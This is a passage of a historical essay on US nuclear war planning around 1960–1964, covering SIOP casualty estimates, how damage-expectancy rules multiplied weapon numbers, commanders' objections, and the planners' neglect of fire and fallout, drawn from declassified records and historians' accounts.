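In Eastern Europe the plan targeted only military sites, mostly airfields. The Joint Chiefs of Staff expected about 1.4 million casualties there from the alert force and 4 million from the full force. Poland accounted for most of the difference, as its expected casualties rose from 497,000 to 2,636,000. Kennedy asked the Chiefs for details about Poland in January 1962, and their answer was still classified when Burr wrote his post.

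These figures are very hard to reconcile with the table that Ellsberg remembered. The Chiefs described 4 million casualties as about 4 percent of the satellites' population, which implies a population of about 100 million. The 100 million deaths that Ellsberg remembered for Eastern Europe would have been nearly everyone there. Counting fallout for six months instead of three days would narrow the gap, but probably not close it. Either the Chiefs made the two counts in very different ways or Ellsberg's regional breakdown is wrong.

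### Comparing the figures

| Author and date | Attack assumed | Countries and period | Estimate | Evidence | Why it differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net Evaluation Subcommittee, 1958 | Retaliation in 1961, including every city over 25,000 | Soviet bloc and China, 30 days | 196 million dead | Declassified records, National Security Archive | Covers the whole bloc and a very heavy attack on cities |
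| Net Evaluation Subcommittee, 1959 | Retaliation in 1962 by forces already on high alert | Soviet Union, period unclear | 96 million dead | Declassified summary, National Security Archive | Leaves out China |
| Hickey's targeting study, 1959 | Attack on the "optimum mix" | Soviet Union and China, period unclear | Over 35% and 15% casualties | Partly declassified study, National Security Archive | Written before the SIOP existed |
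| Omaha planning staff, about 1960 | SIOP-62, alert force or full force | Soviet Union and China, period unclear | 175 million or 285 million dead | Kaplan's notes, National Security Archive | The full force is far larger |
| Joint Chiefs' first reply, spring 1961 | General war plans carried out in full | Soviet Union and China, six months | 275 million dead, rising to 325 million | Ellsberg's memory | Counts later deaths from injury and fallout |
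| Joint Chiefs' second reply, spring 1961 | The same | Also the rest of Europe and neutral neighbours | About 600 million dead | Ellsberg's memory | Adds fallout across borders |
| Joint Chiefs' answer to Acheson, June 1961 | SIOP-62, alert force or full force, with no losses before launch | Soviet Union and China, 72 hours of fallout | About 145 million or 221 million casualties, from the Chiefs' percentages and Burr's populations | Declassified memorandum, Joint Chiefs of Staff | Stops counting after three days |
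| Net Evaluation Subcommittee, July 1961 | Retaliation after a surprise attack in 1963 | Soviet Union and China, one month | 143 million dead | Declassified summary, National Security Archive | The United States strikes second, with what survives |

Estimates depend heavily on the period over which deaths are counted. In the 1958 study, deaths nearly tripled during the first month. On Ellsberg's graph, they rose by less than a fifth in six months. He wrote in 2009 that the graph began within hours of the attack, which makes such a small rise look odd. In his interview with The Real News Network, however, he placed the first figure "within weeks", by which time most of the early fallout deaths would already have happened.

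The July estimate is almost the same as the one Acheson received for the alert force. That makes sense, because after a surprise attack the United States would have had to retaliate mainly with its alert force. Even the lowest estimate for the full force exceeds 200 million casualties in the two countries, and the planning staff's methods left out deaths from fire.

### What the numbers changed

Ellsberg's attempt to embarrass the Chiefs could hardly succeed when only a handful of people were allowed to read the casualty estimate. There was little military reason to restrict it so tightly inside the government, since a casualty total would not have helped an enemy shoot down a bomber. Kennedy had a better reason to keep the July briefing secret. He was trying to persuade Moscow that he would fight for Berlin, and an estimate of 48 to 71 million dead Americans would have made that harder to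 believe.

He told those present to keep the meeting and its purpose secret, but in November *Look* magazine mentioned the briefing in an article by the journalist Fletcher Knebel. Bundy rebutted the article point by point for Kennedy. Far fewer people attended the next year's briefing, probably because of the leak.

Restricting the estimates also made them harder to check against each other. When Acheson asked about damage to the United States, the Joint Chiefs of Staff replied that the results of the subcommittee's 1959 study were "not available" to them "for this purpose". The wording suggests that they lacked permission to use the study, since they recommended it and so must have known of it. Instead, they gave a general judgment that the country would survive as "an organized and viable nation" and ultimately prevail. Anyone with both papers could have asked what the Chiefs meant by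 "viable", given that the 1959 study had estimated 60 million American deaths within a year.

The estimates did influence some of the people who saw them. Carl Kaysen, a White House aide, wanted Kennedy to have options that would kill fewer people in the Soviet Union. He proposed planning for a limited first strike on the country's few long-range missiles, according to the National Security Archive. Later versions of the SIOP allowed a president to withhold attacks on China and Eastern European countries, which is close to what Shoup had asked for. The overall harm was harder to reduce. Acheson had asked what would happen if the plan concentrated on Soviet nuclear forces, and the Chiefs answered that moving weapons from other targets to military ones would reduce the harm to Soviet society by only a relatively small percentage.

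In 1958 the subcommittee's staff had expected the balance of strength to favour the United States after a war, but by 1963 they concluded that neither side could escape very severe damage, even if the United States struck first. In September 1963 General Leon Johnson, the subcommittee's director, told Kennedy that nothing the country did could prevent unacceptable damage, and Kennedy concluded that the two sides had reached a "nuclear stalemate". The SIOP still kept its option for a pre-emptive attack (National Security Archive, 2018).

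That was the last annual report, perhaps because the results were equally terrible every year. The staff turned to managing crises, and in 1964 studied one in Western Europe. James Goodby, who worked on the study, recalled that McNamara became "visibly angry" at the briefing. The report implied that defending Europe without nuclear weapons would be harder than McNamara had claimed, and would probably cost the allies more. The next day, by Goodby's account, McNamara proposed abolishing the subcommittee.

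In his memorandum to President Johnson, sent with a letter of 23 December 1964, McNamara did not mention any disagreement. He argued that Pentagon offices already did the same work better and that the subcommittee's contribution was now "marginal". Goodby, speaking fifty years later, thought McNamara resented a separate channel through which the military could send its analysis to the White House. He was guessing at the motive, but the subcommittee had just contradicted McNamara. Johnson agreed to the proposal, and the subcommittee was gone by early 1965. The public knew nothing of its work until the 1980s, so nobody outside the government could object that the president had lost a source of estimates that the Secretary of Defense did not control.

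## How damage rules multiplied the number of weapons

In SIOP-62, planners assigned 3,240 weapons to 1,060 aim points, about three to each. One working weapon per aim point would usually have been enough. They added more because any bomber or missile might fail, and the Joint Chiefs' rules set a maximum chance of failure.

One rule was the 75 percent minimum for getting the necessary weapons to the bomb release line, the point where a crew drops its bomb. Other rules set the damage required. Censors cut those figures from an April 1960 draft, but the National Security Archive has worked out what they probably were. The planners needed a 90 percent chance of each of these results: severe damage to nuclear forces, moderate damage to military and government headquarters, and destruction of half the floor space at industrial targets.

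The Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff's glossary defined damage expectancy as the probability of achieving a given degree of damage, taking into account both the weapon's effects and everything that can go wrong on the way to the target.

### Why a 90 percent rule could take three weapons

Suppose that every weapon has the same chance, p, of reaching its aim point and doing the required damage, and that the failure of one makes the failure of another no more likely. A single weapon then fails with probability 1 − p, and all n weapons fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one succeeds is

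1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To reach a required probability P, the planners need

n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − p)

weapons, rounded up to a whole number, where ln is the natural logarithm.

The planners' progress report of October 1960 put the alert force's chance of reaching its targets at 74.5 percent. Take 90 percent, purely for illustration, as the chance that a weapon does enough damage once it arrives. Then p is 0.745 × 0.9, or about 67 percent. Two weapons give 89.1 percent. That falls just short of a 90 percent rule, so the planners need a third, which takes them to 96.4 percent. Other rules give these results for the same weapon:

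| Required probability | Weapons before rounding | Weapons assigned | Probability achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.08 | 2 | 89.1% |
| 90% | 2.07 | 3 | 96.4% |
| 95% | 2.70 | 3 | 96.4% |
| 97% | 3.16 | 4 | 98.8% |
| 99% | 4.15 | 5 | 99.6% |

Each extra weapon helps less than the one before. The second adds 22 percentage points, the third 7 and the fourth a little over 2.

The formula also overstates the value of extra weapons when their failures are linked. If every missile of one type has the same faulty fuze, five of them are no better than one. Planners partly guarded against this by covering an aim point with different kinds of weapons from different bases, as the Joint Chiefs of Staff explained to Kennedy.

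None of this mathematics was secret. The physicist Theodore Postol published fuller formulas for damage expectancy in 1987, according to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear War Plan Option Sought Destruction China Soviet Union Viable Societies* (2018). But the Defense Department kept many of the numbers used in the formulas secret. As late as 2004, its reviewers were still withholding so many of the damage probabilities for SIOP-62 that the rest made little sense.

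### McNamara's visit to Omaha

McNamara visited Omaha in February 1961, two weeks after becoming Secretary of Defense. Vice Admiral Parker found his questions about probabilities "penetrating" but thought him "weak in his knowledge of weapons effects". McNamara saw problems with the damage rules.

Herbert York, the Pentagon's director of research and engineering, said the planners would need half the force if they accepted a 70 percent probability of severe damage instead of 90 percent, and twice the force if they wanted 99 percent.

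The formula gives almost exactly the same ratios as York. Changing the rule changes P but not ln(1 − p), so the number of weapons is proportional to ln(1 − P). For a 70 percent rule that is ln(0.3), which is 52 percent of the ln(0.1) for a 90 percent rule. For 99 percent it is ln(0.01), exactly twice ln(0.1), so going from 90 to 99 percent takes as many additional weapons as reaching 90 percent. York's ratios therefore hold however reliable the weapons are, although rounding to whole weapons makes them less exact at any one aim point. York had probably done this calculation himself or seen a table based on it.

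McNamara also noticed that if planners aim four weapons at one spot to make sure that one arrives, several will probably arrive. If each weapon has a 74.5 percent chance of arriving, the chance that at least three will arrive is 73 percent. This was why he expected so much fallout. As the National Security Archive points out, his reasoning left out weapons that the enemy might destroy before launch, so it fits an American first strike better than retaliation.

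### Stricter rules and gloomier assumptions

The planners wanted more than 90 percent assurance for their most important targets. Admiral Burke complained in November 1960 that they were seeking 97 percent for 202 aim points. In the example, reaching 97 percent takes a fourth weapon. Across many aim points, it takes about 52 percent more weapons than reaching 90 percent. Hickey's study, the basis of Eisenhower's policy, had found that forces giving between 75 and 90 percent assurance of delivery should be enough to deter a war.

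The planners later cut the list of aim points requiring 97 percent to seven, but required 95 percent for 215 others. The Joint Chiefs confirmed the 95 percent figure in their June 1961 answer to Acheson and applied it to targets that directly threatened the United States, according to Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011).

SIOP-62 also exceeded the 75 percent minimum for delivery that the Chiefs had asked for. The Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff recorded an average of about 85 percent. If the weapons are equally reliable, the formula requires 37 percent more of them to reach 85 percent than to reach 75 percent. This is a rough estimate, because the average doesn't show how much the aim points differed.

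The planners could also raise the number of weapons without changing the rules, by assuming that each weapon was less likely to work. In 1961 their committees argued over these assumptions for SIOP-63. One committee thought that 2 percent of bombs would be duds, while SAC's representative wanted 5 percent, the figure from SIOP-62. If the 67 percent weapon in the example already includes a 5 percent allowance for duds, lowering the allowance to 2 percent raises its chance of success to 69 percent. Two weapons then give a 90.5 percent chance, so the third is unnecessary. Most aim points would not be so close to the threshold, and over many of them the number of weapons needed would fall by about 6 percent.

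General Power kept the 5 percent dud rate for bombs because crews make mistakes, but some of his other choices were more optimistic. He overruled SAC's representative and accepted a dud rate of 2.7 percent instead of 5 for missile warheads. He halved SIOP-62's deduction of 1 percent for every 100 nautical miles that a bomber flew through unknown defences. He also dropped the "clobber factor", a similar deduction for unknown hazards in low-level flight, because nobody could work out an accurate number.

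SIOP-62 was too optimistic in one respect, because it had no specific allowance for bombers and missiles that a Soviet attack would destroy on the ground. The staff studied the matter in late 1961 and concluded that enemy action was the biggest single cause of losses before launch. When Power included these losses in SIOP-63, each weapon's estimated chance of success fell, so each target needed more weapons.

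Burke also objected to how the planners calculated damage. They counted a weapon that missed as doing none, although, he wrote, "misses will kill a lot of Russians and Chinese". They also did not fully count the damage that a bomb on one aim point would do at the next. The Atlantic command's representative in Omaha asked them to include these overlapping effects in SIOP-63. The effects mattered most in big cities with many aim points close together. According to Burr, the planners assigned about 80 weapons to greater Moscow.

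### Comparisons with Hiroshima and Nagasaki

To make sense of the damage rules, McNamara asked how many weapons the planners would assign to a city like Hiroshima or Nagasaki. They said three weapons of 80 kilotons each. (A kiloton is the force of a thousand tons of TNT.) York's answer was weapons totalling one megaton, or 1,000 kilotons. Both answers come from the records of the February visit.

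The National Security Archive's *U.S. Strategic Nuclear Policy* (2011), a review of a documentary about nuclear strategy, gives a third estimate. It says SAC's planners calculated that destroying a target like Hiroshima would take 300 to 500 kilotons, 20 to 30 times the force of the actual bomb. The review cites Rosenberg's and Kaplan's 1983 histories. The three estimates probably rest on different assumptions about the target and the weapons, but no record shows what those assumptions were.

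The planners' own answer is the lowest, but it still comes to 240 kilotons, about eleven times the yield of the 22-kiloton bomb that devastated Nagasaki. They chose a weapon nearly four times as powerful as that bomb and assigned three of them in case some failed to arrive. A single bomber got through in 1945, but a crew attacking the Soviet Union would have had to get past air defences. Each weapon had a 74.5 percent chance of arriving, so on average only about two of the three would.

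The extra power is harder to justify, since a much smaller bomb had already wrecked the city. The planners asked for it partly because they measured damage from blast but not from fire. In practice, a Soviet city might have received far more than 240 kilotons. The average weapon in SIOP-62 had a yield of about 2.4 megatons, based on Kaplan's total for the full force.

### The commanders' objections

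Several of the country's most senior officers wrote that the rules had gone too far. Burke, among the first, cabled his commanders on 22 November 1960 that the services should treat the plan as a "good first effort" and reconsider the damage rules. He also thought the list of essential targets, then 750 aim points, was too long. In formal comments that the Chiefs circulated on 30 December, he wrote that the rules led to "damage levels and population casualties beyond those which appear to be required".

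General George Decker, the Army's chief of staff, sent his assessment on 17 January 1961. He thought the damage rules were excessive and the plan reflected what the available forces could do. He argued that with more precise objectives, the United States could neutralise its enemies with the same effort or less.

Admiral Felt, the Pacific commander, cabled the next day that his review had confirmed "doubts in my mind". He compared the planned damage with what a fairly small bomb had done to Hiroshima, and said this showed "the extremes to which we have gone in our plans". He warned that so many weapons going off could be "a hazard to ourselves as well as our enemy".

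Vice Admiral Fitzhugh Lee, the acting commander in the Atlantic, made the most specific criticism, arguing that the full force would do more damage than the Chiefs' own targeting policy called for. He asked them to decide what the country had to accomplish if deterrence failed, so that planners could measure the attack against that goal.

These men had their own interests. Burke wanted aircraft carriers to keep a part in the plan, Lee wanted Polaris missiles aimed at cities, and both Decker and Lee complained that SAC dominated the planning staff. A smaller role for SAC's bombers would have suited the Army and the Navy. But anyone with the figures could check their main point, and Kistiakowsky, who was not in any of the services, reached much the same conclusion.

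The Defense Atomic Support Agency, a Pentagon body that dealt with nuclear weapons, reached the opposite conclusion. In a study attached to a Joint Chiefs paper of 9 December 1960, it found that the alert force would do the damage that the guidance required without going far beyond it. According to the National Security Archive, the agency reached this result by comparing the damage that one high-yield weapon and one low-yield weapon would each do to an industrial site. The finding is weak evidence against the commanders, because the planners often assigned several weapons to a site and the follow-on force would have added more. The agency also judged the damage by the guidance, which Burke and the others were disputing.

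The planners had a serious argument. General Twining wrote in 1959 that winning a general war was so vital that any error of judgment should fall on the safe side. Power agreed. When the Atlantic command objected to the allowance for bad weather and darkness, he replied that it was better to be pessimistic about American capability and plan accordingly. Nobody had ever fought a war with these missiles, and bombers from a single surviving base could destroy several American cities.

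That is a good reason to aim three weapons at a bomber base, but a much weaker reason to aim three at a steelworks, which could not be used to attack the United States. Extra weapons could also make an attack more dangerous for Felt's own forces and allies, who were downwind of the targets.

Burke and Decker belonged to the Joint Chiefs, who had approved the plan on 2 December. They had access to its methods and understood them, so secrecy cannot explain why their objections failed that winter. In June 1961 Power sent the Chiefs a study of his methods, promising "improvements and refinements". The Atlantic and Pacific representatives attached dissents in which they said that almost nothing had changed.

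Secrecy did help Power shut down a test of the plan. In August 1961 the Navy sent Omaha the results of its own computer simulation of SIOP-62. Power considered the simulation's assumptions unrealistic, and complained that civilian organisations had taken part and might have compromised the war plan. He then stopped his own staff's war games, in which teams of officers played the two sides, and had the material destroyed. He also asked the Chiefs to make other commands stop any games involving SAC's forces.

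The Navy was confident that nothing had leaked. The Chiefs barred civilian contractors from war games of current plans, but let commanders keep testing the parts that concerned them. In November a new war-gaming group under the Chiefs asked the staff in Omaha for their SIOP-62 material and learned that none was left. A possible leak through contractors was a reason to exclude contractors, but not to destroy the work of cleared officers. A more limited computer study of the plan survived, according to the official history of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff.

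### A mistake or a high standard?

A calculation is mistaken if someone with the same inputs can show that the answer is wrong. By that test, the planners' basic arithmetic seems to have been sound, and York's ratios were right. The 90 percent rule was a choice, so no calculation could show it to be false. A critic could only argue that 90 percent was higher than the rule's purpose required, as Lee did when he asked the Chiefs to define the task.

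The planners also made mistakes. When they estimated how much fallout would reach friendly countries, they assumed that one weapon would arrive at each aim point, even though they had assigned several to most aim points and, by their own delivery figures, could often expect two or more to get through. Treating a weapon that missed as having no effect was reasonable for deciding whether a bomber base would survive, but it made no sense for estimating how many people would die.

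A cleared officer could find mistakes like these by hand calculation, but lowering a standard takes authority over the people who set it. The Chiefs had that authority, but in the guidance for SIOP-63 they kept the 90 percent rule for nuclear targets such as bomber bases and missile sites. McNamara, who had questioned the rule in his first month, accepted the plan in June 1962 and praised Power's staff.

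For SIOP-64 the Chiefs generally kept the figure at 90 percent but raised it to 95 percent for the most urgent nuclear targets. The Joint Staff, which worked for them, conceded in 1964 that such high figures "may not be consistent with economical weight of effort" and recommended clearer instructions. The guidance did discourage exceeding 95 percent at any aim point, except for the highest-priority targets.

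### The loop between targets and weapons

York described how many weapons a damage rule would require, but the planners kept assigning weapons after they had enough. The ground rules that Blouin and Ingelido circulated in September 1960 limited them to the weapons needed for the desired destruction, but also required them to find a task for every force available at any time in 1961. They were to use the follow-on force to raise the chance of success at targets that the alert force had already attacked, and to reach lower-priority targets. If every weapon must have a target, the need for weapons no longer limits how many go into the plan.

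Relaxing the damage rule would therefore not have removed any weapons from SIOP-62, because the planners would have moved the spare ones to other aim points. The rule mattered more for the next budget, since the services could use it to show that they had too few weapons.

The Strategic Air Command (SAC) worked out its weapons needs from target lists before the SIOP existed. Its *Atomic Weapons Requirements Study for 1959* (1956) begins by selecting and justifying targets, then covers forces, accuracy and reserves, followed by the weapons and damage criteria. With this method, a longer target list leads to a request for more weapons.

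The number of targets and the number of weapons each pushed the other up. Intelligence officers found more Soviet installations, and planners added them to the target list. The damage rules required two, three or four weapons for each new aim point. The services asked for those weapons, and the planners assigned them targets when they arrived. In 1961 the Pacific command's representative in Omaha complained that the planners found a use for every weapon made available.

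The historian David Rosenberg gave the fullest early account of this process in *The Origins of Overkill*, a 1983 article that drew on wide research in government archives, including Burke's papers. As the National Security Archive summarises it, intelligence estimates encouraged the Air Force to demand weapons for an ever longer list of targets, and the other services could not restrain it. Eisenhower had only weeks left in office when, according to Rosenberg, he came to see the SIOP as possibly "an engine generating escalating force requirements" instead of a rational way to control planning.

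Admiral Roy Johnson, who became deputy director of the planning staff in January 1962, believed that SAC's officers wanted this result. They "never seemed to be satisfied that to kill once was enough," he said in 1980, because overkill brought SAC prestige and created a need for more forces and a larger budget. Johnson saw the work from inside, but he was a Navy officer recalling it almost twenty years later. Even officers without this motive would have produced much the same plan by following the damage rules and the instruction to use every weapon.

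Later guidance tied the standard to the arsenal even more clearly. For SIOP-63, the Chiefs allowed the planners to lower the required damage if they had too few weapons, and to exceed it at some targets if they had more. The SIOP-64 guidance called 90 percent "highly desirable and probably attainable with the available forces". A standard that depends on what the forces can achieve cannot show that the forces are too large. When SIOP-63 took effect in August 1962, commanders had committed 3,419 weapons to it, and the staff expected 3,711 by December.

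McNamara tried to stop longer target lists from justifying more weapons. He considered a force large enough if it could retaliate by destroying, for example, 30 percent of the Soviet population and half of its industry, a standard known as "assured destruction". But he did not apply this limit to the SIOP, and its planners went on using whatever weapons he bought. He later admitted that he "never did modify the SIOP to reflect realistic alternatives."

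The United States had many more warheads in the 1980s than in 1961, but planners still argued that they did not have enough to meet their very severe damage rules, according to the National Security Archive. General Lee Butler, who became SAC's last commander, concluded that "something was quite wrong here." More reasonable damage rules came only in the early 1990s, along with the cuts to the target list.

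Outsiders still have trouble judging such claims. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. By then, some were already calling for a larger American force to deter Russia and China at the same time. The Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear Targeting Project* (2026) argues that the technical case for the size of that force is largely subjective, abstract or hidden.

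## Fire, fallout and climate effects missing from the calculations

The SIOP's planners calculated damage expectancy from blast. They did not count the fires a weapon would start, and they treated fallout as a side effect to limit. Leaving out fire made the plan look less destructive than it was. It also made each weapon look weaker, so some targets seemed to need more weapons than they did.

### How blast, fire and fallout destroy

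A nuclear explosion drives a wall of compressed air outwards. The extra pressure, called overpressure, crushes large buildings, and the wind that follows knocks down trees and throws people about. Engineers measure overpressure in pounds per square inch (psi).

The explosion also gives off a flash of heat, which arrives before the blast and sets fire to exposed material, including beds and sofas behind windows. The blast puts out some of these fires and starts others by breaking gas lines and stoves. If enough fires burn at once, they can merge into a firestorm, or mass fire, which draws in hurricane-force winds from all sides. *The Physical Consequences of Nuclear Weapons Use* (Frankel, Scouras and Ullrich, 2015) reports that a firestorm at Hiroshima burned for several hours and destroyed 4.5 square miles of the city. It attributes most of the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki to burns.

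Fallout comes mainly from weapons that explode on or near the ground. The fireball lifts soil and debris, which mix with the radioactive remains of the bomb and come down over hours or days, often far downwind. A weapon that explodes high in the air produces much less fallout nearby.

Blast was the easiest of these effects to calculate. Air behaves much the same everywhere, so engineers could scale up their results from small explosions and needed to know fairly little about the target. By the early 1950s, analysts in Air Force intelligence were predicting blast damage by giving each kind of structure a Vulnerability Number. Fire was harder to predict because it depended on the weather and on details of construction. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a 1979 study for the Senate, explained that cautious planners counted on the effects they could predict and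 assumed the worst about the rest, which for them meant the least damage. That is sensible for someone who must be sure of destroying a target, but the study warned other readers that the actual damage would probably be greater than the military calculations showed.

### One bomb over the Pentagon

Lynn Eden, a historian of nuclear weapons at Stanford University, began her book *Whole World on Fire* (2004) with a 300-kiloton bomb exploding 1,500 feet above the Pentagon on a clear day. Burr (2004), in *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms*, quotes her result that within tens of minutes a mass fire would cover 40 to 65 square miles, everything within 3.5 or 6.4 miles. The larger distance must be a slip, because a circle with a radius of 6.4 miles has an area of 129 square miles. An area of 65 square miles needs a radius of about 4.6 miles, so someone probably swapped the digits.

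For comparison, the Office of Technology Assessment calculated that a one-megaton air burst produces a little over 5 psi at four miles, enough to wreck most houses. The distance at which blast reaches a given pressure grows with the cube root of the yield, so a 300-kiloton burst would produce the same pressure at 4 × 0.3^(1/3), or about 2.7 miles.

| Effect of a 300-kiloton bomb | Radius | Area | Compared with blast |
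|---|---|---|---|
| Blast of 5 psi | 2.7 miles | 23 square miles | 1 |
| Mass fire, lower estimate | 3.5 miles | 38 square miles | 1.7 |
| Mass fire, higher estimate | 4.6 miles | 66 square miles | 2.9 |

In the lower estimate, the fire reaches 30 percent further than the blast and covers 70 percent more ground, because area grows with the square of the radius. Eden's "very conservative estimate" was that mass fires double the damage. A 1990 study for the Defense Nuclear Agency, which researched weapons effects for the Pentagon, put the radius of fire damage at two to five times that of blast damage, which would mean 4 to 25 times the area. The study presumably compared fire with the higher blast pressures that wreck stronger buildings, since those pressures do not reach as far.

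As bombs get bigger, the range of their fire grows faster than the range of their blast. In perfectly clear air, the distance at which a bomb delivers a given amount of heat grows with the square root of its yield, while the distance for a given blast pressure grows with the cube root. The average weapon in SIOP-62 was about eight times as powerful as Eden's bomb. Its blast would reach twice as far and its heat 2.8 times as far, so the fire would cover roughly three to six times the area of the blast. Haze would lower that ratio because it absorbs heat over long distances.

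In *Book Review on Fire*, the physicist Peter Zimmerman (2005) objected that Eden's choice of a low burst understated blast damage. He wrote that she should have set the burst at about 5,000 feet for a comparison with the Hiroshima bomb. The table largely avoids this problem because it uses a general blast radius for air bursts. Harold Brode, a physicist who had studied nuclear blast for decades, defended the low burst in a letter to Physics Today (2005), on the grounds that the Pentagon has several underground levels and an attacker would need very high pressure to collapse them.

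Experts disagree even about whether blast or fire destroyed more of Hiroshima. Zimmerman wrote in an earlier review of Eden's book, *Whole World on Fire*, that blast destroyed a far larger area there than fire did. Frankel and colleagues write that the fire damage extended well beyond the damaging blast. Which area was larger probably depends on how much damage counts as destruction. By the same scaling, a blast pressure of 5 psi would have reached about one mile at Hiroshima, covering 3 square miles compared with 4.5 for the fire. But weaker blast damaged buildings much further out.

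### Methods inherited from the Second World War

The Air Force left fire out of its damage calculations after the Second World War, even though fire had done enormous damage to cities during the war. Eden attributes this to methods that planners inherited from wartime analysts who had concentrated on what explosives do to structures. She calls an inherited way of defining and solving problems an "organizational frame". In this case the frame determined which effects people studied, and the resulting studies reinforced it.

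Brode described how this began. The American teams that surveyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki had instructions to measure blast damage, and some complained that fire had made it harder to assess. Structural engineers helped develop the targeting method, but no comparable experts on fire took part. At a nuclear test in Nevada in March 1953, the government filmed the blast tearing apart a wooden house, and the pictures became famous. The testers had made the house highly fire-resistant so that they could measure the blast better.

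Diplomats learned to think the same way. A 1957 outline for a briefing of Under Secretary of State Christian Herter called blast the "primary destruction agent" for buildings and recommended taking cover against heat. Burr points out that people sheltering in a basement beneath a mass fire would not be safe from the heat or carbon monoxide.

After years of this research, blast looked predictable and fire did not, partly because nobody had put the same effort into predicting it. Brode thought the first plans for using atomic bombs might have been different if fire had received equal effort early on.

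Zimmerman took Eden to be alleging a conspiracy to hide the effects of fire. In Physics Today, Eden denied making that claim. Brode doubted there was a conspiracy because he thought he had been too involved to miss one. Habit explains the omission better than the planners' interests, which were mixed. Leaving out fire helped the services argue for more weapons, but Frankel and colleagues note that counting it would have let planners claim more damage from each weapon.

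### What critics and planners said about SIOP-62

Several senior officials noticed the omission while planners were preparing the first SIOP. In October 1960 Rear Admiral Paul Blackburn, of Admiral Burke's staff, wrote questions about the Omaha planners' methods. One, according to the National Security Archive, concerned the cumulative effects of an attack, such as fires burning more fiercely because other bombs had destroyed the pumping stations. In November Secretary Gates had his military assistant write to General Power that considering only blast had perhaps increased the number of weapons "unrealistically". Two days later Kistiakowsky complained to Eisenhower that the planners had neglected heat, fire and fallout. In December Burke told his admirals that "it is certain that there will be many firestorms". He added that even the ruined facilities at Hiroshima, which nobody ever repaired,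 would not have met the plan's standard for damage.

Power's staff answered in a June 1961 study, which censors cut heavily before its release. The analysts wrote that the spread of fire depended on many conditions, and that firestorms were "not a special characteristic of nuclear explosions. They may or may not occur." They cited Nagasaki as a city bombed without a firestorm. The physicist Theodore Postol later disputed this, calling Nagasaki "Hiroshima in a fireplace" because the fire climbed the city's upward-sloping valley as if it were a flue.

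The planners had some reason to distrust estimates of fire. In 1952 three analysts at RAND concluded that a five-megaton bomb would cause a firestorm out to four miles. Blast of 5 psi from the same bomb would reach nearly seven miles, so on RAND's figures the firestorm would have burned mostly what the blast had already wrecked. Eden estimates about the same firestorm radius for a bomb with one-seventeenth of that yield. With estimates so far apart, a planner could hardly choose one with confidence. But leaving fire out meant counting its damage as zero, and the planners never argued that fires would do no damage.

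### The attempt to add fire

Brode began working on the problem in the late 1970s at Pacific-Sierra Research, a private research company, and persuaded the Defense Nuclear Agency to pay for studies of it. In 1983 he and Richard Small answered the objection about weather and fuel. An ordinary city fire starts in one place, and its spread depends on the wind and nearby buildings. A nuclear explosion starts a great many fires at once, so a wide area can burn even if no single fire spreads far. They argued that planners could therefore predict fire damage with "useful consistency" and as reliably as blast damage, despite uncertainty about the weather and civil defence.

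Blast also depends on local conditions such as hills, buildings and layers of hot air, but according to Frankel and colleagues, present-day prediction tools largely ignore such complications. Planners always included blast in their calculations despite this uncertainty.

During the 1980s Brode and his colleagues developed a way to combine fire and blast in one Vulnerability Number, which the planning staff in Omaha could have used. But in the early 1990s Vice Admiral Michael Colley, the staff's deputy director, cancelled further research. He believed that nobody could predict fire and that planners did not need to. "Fire is gravy," he said, because it "just makes everything worse." Ignoring fire is reasonable for an officer who only has to make sure a target is destroyed, but it doesn't help anyone decide how many weapons are enough or estimate how many people living near the target will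 die.

Eden thought Brode had made real progress in winning support, but Frankel and colleagues write that the attempts to build a reliable tool for predicting fire "were all judged failures". They also write that even if planners cannot predict what fire will do to a particular target, they can make a useful statistical estimate of how much it will add to the overall destruction, which settles part of the argument. Records of the decision to end the research were still classified when Burr wrote in 2004. Without them, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the research ended because the method did not work or because the staff did not want it.

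The gap remained after the SIOP ended. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) describes Pentagon estimates that still dealt mainly with blast and some fallout, and lists fire among the effects that need more study. No one had asked the agency that maintains the models to fill this gap. The Pentagon requires a written estimate of collateral damage before it uses conventional weapons, but the committee found that the requirement for nuclear weapons was narrower.

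### What the public could know about fire

Information about the effects of fire was largely public. In 1950 the physicist Hans Bethe published maps in Scientific American comparing the effects of a 10-kiloton and a 10-megaton bomb, and noted how much fire damage larger bombs would cause. The government's Office of Civil Defense asked the Stanford Research Institute to review how nuclear fires start and spread, including the influence of cloud, rain, snow and terrain. By 1979 a public congressional study had explained why military planners discounted fire.

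Secrecy cannot explain why planners left fire out of their calculations. They knew about it, and so did Gates, Burke and Kistiakowsky, who had access to the plan and complained. Zimmerman blamed the slow adoption of new ideas mainly on inertia, and pointed out that no reliable way to calculate mass fires existed until the 1980s.

Secrecy did make the omission harder to challenge. Outsiders could learn that fire was missing, but without the target list and the damage figures they could not show how many fewer weapons the plan would have needed if planners had counted it. Cleared officials also lost evidence. In February 1957 John Morse, an assistant to the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote that a Pentagon study had criticised planners for overlooking "bonus" effects, meaning damage beyond what they had calculated, and had concluded that smaller weapons could do the job. Morse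 reported that the Pentagon "rigorously suppressed" the study and destroyed every copy, so even people with the highest clearances could not read it.

### Limits on fallout

The rules for the plan addressed fallout but not fire. In July 1960 the Army and Navy wanted to restrict explosions at ground level, partly to protect friendly troops and civilians downwind. The Air Force saw no need for further limits. That October, according to the National Security Archive, the planners assumed that every weapon would explode at ground level, with an average yield of 3.8 megatons.

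The planners later reduced the number of surface bursts in Eastern Europe. Burr reported in 2009 that the official history of SIOP-62 shows the plan's radiation would still have exceeded the "dosage limits set by JCS". Elsewhere the planning staff said that SIOP-62 had stayed within the prescribed levels because many weapons would explode in the air. They may have reached that conclusion because they counted only one weapon per aim point when they estimated fallout.

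For SIOP-63, the Joint Chiefs told planners to protect "friendly, neutral, and satellite areas" around the Soviet Union and China. This was one of the hardest parts of preparing the plan, and the guidance was still too loose to stop fallout from building up in some places. Burr suspects that the limits conflicted with the required levels of damage and that the damage requirements took priority, though the details remain classified.

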